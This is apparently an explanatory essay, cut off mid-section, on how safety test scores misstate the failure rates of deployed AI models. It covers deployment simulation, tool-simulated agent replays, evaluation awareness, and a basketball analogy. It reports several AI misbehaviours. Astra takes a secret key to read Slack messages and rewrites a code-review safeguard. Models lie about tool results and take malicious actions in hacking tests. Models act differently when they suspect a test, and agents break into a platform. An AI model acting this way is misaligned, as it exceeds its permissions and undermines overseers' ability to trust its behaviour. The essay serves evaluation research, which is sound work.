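The average can also fall because annoyed users leave. If half of the biology and cybersecurity sessions in the example disappeared, the safeguards would trigger in about 3% of the remaining sessions, even though nobody had improved them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions. Anthropic also changed the safeguards in September, promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

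A different measure, the share of alarms that are false, can make a filter look better in a test than in use. Consider a filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half the requests in a test set are harmful, only about 1% of the filter's alarms are false. In everyday use, perhaps one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, the filter would catch 95 harmful ones and wrongly flag 999 harmless ones, so 91% of its alarms would be false. Its error rates are the same in both settings, but harmless requests make up a much larger share of everyday use.

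### Tests built from an older model's failures

Hard tests also make comparisons between models misleading when the hard cases come from one model's mistakes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and each fails independently on 10% of 1,000 prompts. A tester collects the 100 prompts that A failed and runs both models on them. A scores 0%, while B fails about ten and scores about 90%. If the tester had collected B's failures instead, B would score 0% and A about 90%.

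The example assumes that A fails the same prompts every time. If A instead failed at random, with a 10% chance on each attempt at any prompt, it would also score about 90% on a second run, and the comparison would be fair. Real failures are probably a mixture of the two.

The result also depends on whether the models share weaknesses. If their failures are independent, B fails on 10% of A's failures, the same as its rate on the full set. But if both models learned from similar data, B might fail on 60 of the 100, six times its true rate. It would still look much better than A, which failed on all 100. Testing a new model on its predecessor's failures can therefore overstate both how dangerous it is and how much it has improved.

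OpenAI's figures on mental health fit this pattern. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a new set of test conversations on the subject, along with an update to ChatGPT's default model. The failure rate on that set fell from 74.9% for the August version to 5.6% for the October one, a drop of more than 90%. OpenAI puts the wider reduction in unsatisfactory responses to people in distress at 65–80%, which is still a large improvement. The two figures may not cover the same conversations, but a test built around the older model's weak points would likely exaggerate the progress.

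A more extreme case is a set of attacks on biological safeguards, designed to beat earlier GPT models. Sol refused 5.8% of them and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that the older models' results on these prompts don't represent real use.

The bias can also make a newer model look worse than its predecessor when it does better in real use. On the challenging prompts about emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, the failure rate rose from 18.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But early measurements in real use showed an improvement, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in it.

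OpenAI has tried to correct for using difficult prompts in its test of gender bias, which compares replies to users with typically male and female names. The test uses more than 600 prompts on which an older model, GPT-4o mini, often gave biased answers. OpenAI chose them to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary use and divides the result by ten before publishing it. That may be reasonable for GPT-4o mini, but a newer model could be unbiased on these prompts and still biased on others. The same divisor would not work for other kinds of failure. For violent content from GPT-5.4, it would have to be about 1,200. For non-violent wrongdoing, no divisor would work because the challenging prompts produced no failures.

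A tester who only wants to know which model is better could combine the prompts that either model failed. In the invented example, A and B each fail 100 prompts and share ten of those failures, so the combined pool has 190 prompts and each model fails 53% of them. The comparison is fair, but both models still look about five times worse than they are. To learn the true rate of 10%, the tester needs the full 1,000 prompts or a random sample of them.

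### When rare failures matter more than the average

One objection to this view is that average failure rates in ordinary use are the wrong measure of danger, because they count every failure equally. A chatbot that helps one person plan a murder has done more harm than one that is rude to thousands.

The objection is correct about average failure rates. Suppose a model has a million conversations, including 100 with people who seriously intend to hurt someone. It helps five of those people and makes 200 minor mistakes in the other conversations. Its successor helps ten of them and makes 100 minor mistakes. Total failures fall from 205 to 110, even though dangerous failures double.

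Such failures can also be hard to study in real use because there are so few of them. OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 with older models in small live trials on sensitive conversations, and bad responses were so rare that the results had wide margins of error. Hard tests produce enough failures to study. They can also cover dangers that build up slowly, as when a user is planning violence but no single message shows it.

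Despite this objection, a test score doesn't measure danger, because many test failures are mild. For example, GPT-5's faster version did worse than its predecessor on exploitative sexual content, but OpenAI's researchers read the replies and judged them to be against policy but of low severity. Anyone who weights failures in real use by severity has to do the same for failures in tests, which means giving the mild ones less weight.

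Estimating expected harm requires three numbers for each kind of dangerous conversation: how often it happens, how often the model fails in it, and how much damage a failure does. Of these, challenging prompts come closest to measuring the failure rate, but a random sample of dangerous conversations would measure it better because it would include the ones that every model handles well.

Rare settings sometimes matter most. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing. A low rate of serious flags on everyday coding tasks would have been little help in predicting that break-in. Sol's result on the honeypot test is much closer to what happened, though it would be a very poor forecast of Sol's behaviour in an ordinary office.

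## The view that deployment rates can be forecast from deployment data

A pilot with easy patients and a test full of trick conversations both have the wrong mix of cases for predicting everyday use. A company that has already deployed a model has a record of the actual mix, though the mix may have changed since. People who think developers can forecast failure rates want to use that record to reweight test results or to replace the test prompts with real conversations.

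### Weighting tests by what people ask

The method that takes the least work is to multiply a benchmark's failure rates by how common each kind of request is, as Yu and colleagues recommend. Their appendix does this for 20 models and four kinds of content. It also shows that the paper's main table swaps the results for sexual content and violence, which explains the table's odd figure for sexual content. Claude 3 Haiku actually refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests about violence and extremism, which gives about 1,150 and 120 failures per 100,000 requests.

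Weighting refusal rates by how common each kind of content is can change which model looks safer. On a plain average over the four kinds of content, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests and Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, refused 83%. But Opus refused less of the sexual content than Llama did, and sexual content is by far the most common of the four in real conversations. After weighting, the totals are about 2,000 unrefused requests per 100,000 for Opus and 1,370 for Llama.

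These totals count an erotic story the same as instructions for self-harm. The appendix therefore goes on to an example that includes the cost of each failure. A company runs a chatbot with 1,000 daily users, who send ten requests each, or about 3.65 million a year. To estimate what copyright violations will cost the company, Yu and colleagues multiply that number by four others:

- About 1% of real requests use well-known tricks for getting round a model's rules.
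- GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, gives in to about 0.6% of such attempts when they ask for copyrighted text.
- American courts receive about two copyright lawsuits for every 1,000 takedown notices.
- A typical award is $31,591.

The product is roughly $10,000 a year, but it could easily be off by a factor of ten. The 1% covers all tricks, including those unrelated to copyright, which makes the estimate too high. Using the typical award makes it too low, because a few awards are enormous. A company that wants its expected cost needs the average award, which is about 13 times the typical one if awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The paper offers the calculation as an illustration of how the parts fit together, which seems about right.

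Real requests may also be harder to handle than a benchmark's. A request about self-harm is usually easy to recognise when a test writer wrote it, but a real user may bring up self-harm after forty messages about a break-up. Using real conversations avoids having to guess how hard real requests are.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI's version of this is *deployment simulation*, in which a new model answers messages that people sent to an older one. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

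1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for an automated grader, then count how often each one occurs. That rate is the forecast.
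5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If GPT-5.2 is the old model and GPT-5.4 the new one, the forecast for harassment is the share of GPT-5.2's conversations in which GPT-5.4 would have replied with harassment. The researchers smooth this rate by adding half a failure to the number of failures and one reply to the number of replies. A behaviour that never appears in 100,000 replies therefore gets a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000, because that sample is too small to justify a forecast of zero.

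The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or extremism, and nine involved dishonesty or other misalignment, such as inventing facts or lying about a tool's results.

The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test. They filed forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on April 20, a day before looking at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit the outcomes. However, OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

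The study left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. The comparison is still fair, because the forecasts and the outcomes come from the same kinds of use. But the outcomes are little evidence of the rates in the excluded use, which could differ because, for example, someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat.

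The automated grader has a similar effect. If it misses a third of all harassment, it will probably miss about a third in both the simulation and real use. The forecast will then look accurate even though both measured rates are too low.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know which problems will get worse. Among the kinds of content that also had a set of challenging prompts, the misbehaviour rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

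Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prediction was no change each time, which counted as wrong. Counting these against the prompts is fair, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change. But without extremism, simulation was right nine times out of ten and the prompts seven times out of ten, a gap that could easily be luck.

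The problem with counting only large changes is that nobody knows before release which changes will be large. A developer knows only which ones the simulation predicts will be large. In the results that Williams and colleagues publish for these kinds of content, the simulation predicted 12 changes of at least 1.5-fold and got the direction right for 10 of them, which is still good. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation's predictions were right 20 times and predictions from the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

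Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, along with forecasts from two simpler methods. The first uses GPT-5.2's rates unchanged. The second converts scores on challenging prompts into rates in everyday use, using a line the researchers fitted to the results of the three earlier models.

| Failures per 100,000 replies | Observed | Simulation | No change | Converted from challenging prompts |
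|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | none |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | none |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | none |

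Converting scores on challenging prompts into forecasts of everyday rates is better than treating the scores as everyday rates, and it works quite well for harassment. But the conversion is fragile because it relies on a line fitted to only three points. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the true rate. Simulation did better than the conversion in six of the nine categories where both were possible. The statistical test also favours simulation (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected a mistake in the converted forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat the result as confirmed.

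Simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were true. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence that it is more accurate (p = 0.66).

That average depends on very few categories, because errors in common kinds of misbehaviour affect it most. The simulation predicted less than half the true rate of fabricated facts, and would have had the better average without that category. But it also correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, and would have done much worse had it missed that. The comparison therefore seems undecided. The simulation came closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where rates moved by at least 1.5-fold, but in only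 three of the nine where they moved less. A forecast of no change is hard to beat when little changes, but it can never predict a new problem.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and observed rates, over 60 forecasts. Some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others, so any method that can separate the common kinds from the rare ones will get a high correlation. The typical size of the errors is a more useful measure. On average, the forecasts were too high or too low by a factor of 1.75.

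### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

A test for harassment finds only harassment, whereas simulation produces ordinary replies to ordinary messages, so auditors can also search those replies for problems that nobody thought to test for.

The researchers could test this on only one case. Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT sometimes opened its web browser to do a calculation and then behaved as though it had searched for something, which the researchers call *calculator hacking*. When they simulated GPT-5.1's release in hindsight, their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. One success with a fairly common behaviour is encouraging, but it is little evidence of what the audit would miss.

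An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that any new kind occurs in at most about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, and very rarely fewer than ten times. The conclusion depends on the audit detecting any behaviour that appears at least ten times. That is plausible for a crude trick with a browser, but less so for subtle dishonesty, which the auditor may mistake for an honest error. Much rarer failures could be missing from the sample, and forecasting them takes other methods.

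### Why the forecasts went wrong

Calculator hacking also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted that it would be much rarer than in GPT-5.2, but it was three times as common. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was too low by a factor of 21.

An error like this can come from the conversations or from the replay. People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they asked GPT-5.2, or GPT-5.4 may have behaved differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. That gives three rates to compare:

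**forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on old conversations ÷ replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations ÷ real rate)**

The first ratio on the right measures the change in traffic, because the model and the simulator stay the same. The second measures the flaws of the simulator, because the traffic stays the same. Kitagawa made the same division between a change in mix and a change in rates within classes, except that here the parts multiply. The two ratios can also cancel, so if new traffic makes a failure twice as common and the simulator also doubles the failure's measured rate, the forecast will be exactly right by accident.

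Most of the large errors came from the simulator. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulator, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The simulator alone must therefore have made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, a problem OpenAI has since fixed.

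This is encouraging for the method because engineers can improve a simulator but have little control over what people will type next month. It matches Allcott's experience with energy reports less closely than one might expect, since those forecasts failed because later sites differed in ways the records didn't show. ChatGPT's traffic changed little from one release to the next, presumably because mostly the same people kept using it for the same things.

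For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt and other settings. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Forecasts without a company's private data

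Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's conversations, so outsiders would have to trust the company's forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method on WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They picked 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply.

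The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. They correctly indicated which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low for a decision about a single release, but an outside auditor could use the forecasts to learn roughly which problems are common and which are rare.

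Replaying WildChat conversations gets both the frequency and the difficulty of each subject from the same data. This is a better use of WildChat than the calculation in Yu and colleagues' appendix, which takes only the frequency from WildChat and gets the difficulty from a benchmark.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Graders need it to detect some kinds of dishonesty, since the reasoning may show that the model invented a fact. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody has tested whether old public chats would work as well for another company's models. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, which may make it an unusually good match for OpenAI.

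### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chatbot's conversations. An agent may take hundreds of actions on a task, and each depends on the state of files, websites and other people's software at that moment. Recreating all of that is often impossible. Running an unreleased model on the real systems would risk causing the accidents that the forecast is meant to predict.

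OpenAI addresses this by using a second model to simulate the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, this *tool simulator* writes what the computer would have returned. OpenAI tested it on about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had run in Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a library of real tool outputs, and read-only access to network services.

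To test how realistic the simulated runs were, another model compared a real run with a simulated one and chose which was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. Guessing would give 50%. Replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself also gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones.

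In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with Sol on the same 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor raised serious flags on 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. In one of the tasks flagged for Astra, a user had asked it to look into duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra rewrote a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live.

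The two models worked on the same tasks, so a difference in the mix of tasks can't explain the 53% drop. The counts are small, so chance could account for some of it, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The average also doesn't show that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. Astra's simulated runs fooled the judge 42.6% of the time, slightly less often than in the earlier study. OpenAI's engineers also use Codex differently than its customers do, and the company says the results are more informative about risks inside OpenAI than outside. OpenAI published the results on the day of Astra's release, before anyone could check them against customers' use.

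### When a model recognises a test

Reweighting a test assumes that the model responds to a request the same way in the test as in real use. This may be false if the model recognizes that someone is testing it. Such recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, can change the failure rate within a class of cases. In the invented deployment with 2% hostile requests, the model fails on 20% of those requests, and its overall failure rate is 0.84%. If suspecting a test lowered its failure rate on hostile test prompts to 10%, a perfectly weighted forecast would be 0.64%.

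Models can tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier runs and asked which were tests. It identified 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional tests, depending on the kind of test, and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Much of this was easy because many tests look like exam questions or require the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or doing homework.

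A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted. In its own reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2–26.8% of runs on alignment tests. It thought about how someone would grade or monitor it much more often, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62–76% of those runs. In simulated deployments, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. This may be the best argument for replaying conversations, because a test made of real messages doesn't look like a test, in addition to having the right mix of subjects.

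That advantage could shrink as models improve. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% of Sol's and 0.76% of the original runs. When it excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that Astra put into words doesn't explain its better record.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), a review, reports that researchers examining the internals of Anthropic's Claude Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning.

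Anthropic also looks for awareness of a test that a model doesn't put into words. For each transcript in its behaviour tests, an investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, looks at what a model writes in its reasoning. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that Astra showed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. Partly for that reason, Apollo doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

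Neither number is enough to correct a forecast. cheema complains that Anthropic's safety report gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. If awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, the true failure rate could be higher or lower than the measured rate, or about the same if the effects cancel out.

The experiments that do measure an effect disagree about its direction. Two suggest that tests make models look too safe:

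- Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research. As Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, explains, models act covertly more often when researchers suppress their awareness of a test, and less often when researchers add to it.
- In a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task with bait in it. With one added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and its author calls it very tentative.

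In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

They then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the test's true purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may try to get past the obstacle because it thinks the examiners want it to.

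This might also explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added line mentioned a benchmark that measured behaviour, which nearly reveals the purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* similarly reports that Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, went along with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. So counting how often a model suspects a test is of little use without recording what it thinks the test is for.

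Test results can be hard to interpret even when a model correctly suspects that it is in a simulation. The Astra report describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which Astra worked on simulated hacking problems with internet access that seemed accidental. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it took malicious actions outside the task, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, which it was. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the 12% rate greatly overstates the danger. But OpenAI's report notes that other companies' models have called real surroundings simulated before taking unauthorized actions.

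The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several proposed remedies: making tests more like real use, keeping information about tests out of training data, and directly suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations is the fullest version of the first remedy. Where that isn't possible, a developer could at least measure the gap between tests and real use for each kind of task, which Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI has begun to do.

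### Traffic unlike the past

Every forecast in the ChatGPT study was about a model that replaced a similar one in the same product. Simulation worked fairly well there because last month's conversations were a good sample of next month's. Williams and colleagues warn that new applications, new connections to other software, world events and the seasons can all change what people ask. They also say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do or access.

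Suppose an assistant can draft emails but not send them, and its developer wants to add a send button. Old conversations contain no requests to send anything, so a replay of them will contain no emails sent to the wrong person. If 5% of requests after the change involve sending an email and 2% of those go wrong, the change adds 100 failures per 100,000 requests, nearly as many as GPT-5.4's failures on sexual content. The forecast would include none of them, however many old conversations the developer replayed. Weighting by frequency would also miss them, because a request that nobody could make has a frequency of zero in the old data.

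A more capable model can change what people ask for even if the product has no new features. People stop asking for things that an old model does badly, and start again when they hear that the new one can do them. A replay of an old conversation also stops after the new model's next turn, whereas a real user reads the result and decides what to ask for next. In early trials, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't improve their estimates much. But those trials were on ChatGPT, where a user can ignore a bad answer. Simulating later turns may matter more for agents, because a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder changes what the agent has to work with in the next turn.

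Products can change this much within weeks. OpenAI published its forecast for Astra on September 3, 2026, based on coding tasks set by its own staff. On September 29, it added an appendix on *dots* to the same safety report. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra, and OpenAI describes them as built to handle everything.

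## Does performance fall as a performer takes on more? Evidence from basketball

An agent that handles everything will get tasks nobody would have given its predecessors. If people hand over the easiest work first, an agent's success rate should fall as its share of the work grows, even if the agent doesn't change. Basketball analysts have argued for about twenty years over whether something like this happens to players, and they have records of more than a million attempts to score.

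### Possessions, usage and skill curves

In basketball, two teams of five players try to throw a ball through each other's hoop. A *possession* is one team's turn with the ball. It ends when the team scores, misses and the opponents pick up the ball, or loses the ball without shooting (a *turnover*). Most successful shots are worth two points, and those from far away three. Teams in the NBA, the American professional league, score a little more than one point per possession. The differences between teams are small, so analysts usually give *points per 100 possessions*. A team has about 92 possessions in a game, so one extra point per 100 possessions is almost one extra point per game.

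A player's *usage rate* is the share of his team's possessions that he finishes while he is on the court, by shooting, winning free throws or losing the ball. Squared2020's *Usage and Efficiency* (2017) explains that, strictly speaking, it is a share of scoring chances, since a team that recovers its own missed shot gets another chance in the same possession. The usage rates of the five players on the court add up to 100%, so the average is 20%.

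In 2004, the basketball statistician Dean Oliver proposed describing a scorer with a curve instead of a single number. Oliver's *skill curve*, or *usage curve*, gives a player's points per possession, f(x), when the player uses a share x of the possessions. Very skilled players should have curves that fall only a little as x rises. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, give two reasons to expect the curve to fall. If a team runs more plays for one player, opponents learn to crowd him. If he just shoots more often, the extra shots are ones he used to turn down.

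This is why a player with a small role can have a better rate than a star. During the 2023–24 season, the Dallas Mavericks scored 151 points per 100 possessions that Dwight Powell finished, about 30% above the league average and the best rate on record. But Powell finished only 9.3% of possessions. Joel Embiid, one of the sport's greatest scorers, finished 38.9% and produced 126 points per 100. In *NBA Offenses Got More Efficient by Giving Fewer Shots*, the analyst Neil Paine attributes Powell's rate to the plays he gets. Powell mostly catches passes on his way to the hoop, tips in teammates' misses and takes free throws, while teammates such as Luka Dončić do the harder work.

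According to the statistics site databallr (2026), players in 2026 scored a little over one point per attempt on shots they created themselves, and more than 1.2 on easier shots, which a teammate had set up or which they took after running ahead of the defence. Suppose two equally good players each average 1.05 points on self-created shots and 1.25 on easier ones. If easier shots make up 90% of the first player's attempts and 20% of the second's, the first averages 1.23 points per attempt and the second 1.09, entirely because they take a different mix of shots.

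### Why the raw numbers mislead

Coaches give more shots to better players, so comparing players who shoot a lot with players who shoot a little doesn't reveal the skill curve. Sandholtz, Mortensen and Bornn found that frequent shooters scored more per shot within each region of the court, but this doesn't mean that a poor shooter would improve if he shot more.

Following the same player over time removes only part of this problem. Yet Another Basketball Blog's *Usage vs efficiency and blatant plug 2* (2009) did this with college players and found many who both shot more and made a larger share of their shots, probably because coaches let the players who improved most over the summer shoot more the next year.

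The same thing can happen from one game to the next. Suppose that on a good night, a player would score 130 points per 100 possessions at a usage rate of 15% and 120 at 25%. On a bad night, he would score 100 and 90. On both nights, each extra percentage point of usage lowers his scoring by one point per 100 possessions. But he shoots a lot on good nights and little on bad ones, so the records contain only the 120 at 25% and the 100 at 15%. An analyst who drew a line through them would conclude that each extra percentage point of usage adds two points.

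Skinner (2011), in *The price of anarchy in basketball*, tried to avoid the problem for one player, Ray Allen, by leaving out his first three seasons, when he was still improving quickly. In the later seasons, Allen scored less per shot when he took more of his team's shots. Converted to points, the fitted line is:

**points per shot ≈ 1.50 − 1.24 × (Allen's share of his team's shots)**

Skinner says only that a negative relationship seems "at least plausible". The line has only one data point per season. Skinner chose Allen because his share of the shots had changed a lot over his career. Most players' shares vary too little to reveal a curve, because no coach would ask a great shooter to take hardly any shots or a mediocre one to take most of them.

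A larger study of changing roles also fits the skill curve but doesn't prove it. *Which Offensive Rate Stats Stay the Most Consistent* (Paine, 2010) examined 1,036 cases in which a player's usage rate changed a lot between two seasons. Rebounding and passing rates barely depended on the change in role, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91 between the two seasons. Shooting efficiency was the least stable, at 0.63. Paine suggests that easy shots inflate the efficiency of players with small roles. But shooting may vary more from year to year than rebounding regardless of role, and the study has no comparison group of players whose roles stayed the same.

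### Three estimates of the trade-off

Paine's *Optimizing the ’95 Rockets* reports an early estimate, made by Oliver in 2005, that each extra percentage point of usage lowered a player's scoring by 0.6 points per 100 possessions. An average player who scored 106 at a usage rate of 20% would score 103 at 25%. The loss was about twice as large for players who usually had small roles (below 18%) as for those with large ones (above 23%). Shifting possessions from a star such as Kevin Garnett to a supporting player such as Fred Hoiberg would thus hurt the team a lot, because Hoiberg would get much worse and Garnett only slightly better.

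Oliver's figure is probably too low, since good players and good nights both hide part of the loss. Paine suspected this too, partly because ratings he based on the figure briefly put José Calderón, an efficient player with a moderate role, ahead of the superstar Kobe Bryant. That is weak evidence because it assumes Bryant was better.

In March 2008, Eli Witus, who wrote a basketball blog, found a way round much of the problem by studying *lineups*, the groups of five players on the court together. His method works like this:

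1. Find each player's usage rate and points per 100 possessions over the whole season.
2. Add up the five usage rates in a lineup. If the total is 90%, these players must use more possessions than they normally do, because somebody has to shoot before the 24 seconds allowed by the rules run out. If it is 110%, they must use fewer.
3. Predict the lineup's scoring from the players' season figures, giving more weight to those who use more possessions.
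4. Compare the prediction with what the lineup actually scored.

Players in a low-usage lineup shoot more than usual because of who else is on the court, not because they are having a good night or have improved. Each player is also compared with his own record, so the comparison doesn't favor a lineup just because its players are good.

Witus found that efficiency fell by 1.25 points per 100 possessions for each extra percentage point of usage, twice Oliver's figure. Waiting For Next Year's *The Diff* (2013) quotes his conclusion that players became less efficient when they had to use more possessions and more efficient when they had to use fewer.

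Witus had data from only part of one season. In 2013, an analyst at the blog A Screaming Comes Across the Court repeated the study with five seasons of data, covering 52,900 lineups and 1,073,818 possessions. Among lineups with at least 50 possessions, scoring fell short of the prediction by about 0.9 points (margin of error about 0.7 to 1.1) for each percentage point of usage that the players had to add on average. Grouping nearly all the lineups by their average usage gave about 1.0. A cruder measure of scoring, which counts a recovered miss as a new possession, gave 0.6.

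The analyst also says that a player who adds one percentage point of usage loses about 0.2 points of efficiency, but this looks like the loss to the whole lineup. A typical player uses a fifth of the possessions, so his own efficiency would have to fall by about one point to lower the lineup's by 0.2. If the 0.2 is the lineup's loss, the result is close to Witus's.

Two 2010 Denver Nuggets lineups illustrate the method. They shared four players, and the fifth was either Carmelo Anthony, a high-volume scorer who used 33.4% of possessions, or Joey Graham, who used 16.2%.

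| | With Anthony | With Graham |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the five usage rates | 105.7% | 88.5% |
| Predicted points per 100 possessions | 113.5 | 113.5 |
| Actual points per 100 possessions | 109.6 | 103.5 |

The predictions are the same because Graham was only slightly less efficient than Anthony and took few shots, which gave more weight to his efficient teammates. The lineup actually scored 6.1 fewer points with Graham. The other four players had to take most of the shots Anthony would have taken, and the slope of 0.9 accounts for about half of the drop.

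The other half could easily be luck. The lineup with Anthony had 1,033 possessions, and even over that many, chance typically moves a scoring rate by about 3.5 points per 100 possessions. That lineup also scored less than predicted, although its players had to use fewer possessions than usual. Two lineups prove very little, and the case for the trade-off depends on the average over thousands.

Even when lineups are compared, the slope could be a poor guide to what would happen if one player took on more. The 2013 study ignores the quality of the opposing defence. Its author thinks high-usage lineups face better defenders, which would make the true loss larger than the estimate. On the other hand, opponents crowd a star such as Anthony and leave his teammates with easier shots. When he sits down, his teammates may get worse partly because they lose that help, not only because they shoot more.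 A reader of the blog also suggested that the worst player in a low-usage lineup might take all the extra shots while the others play as usual.

### The next possession and the average possession

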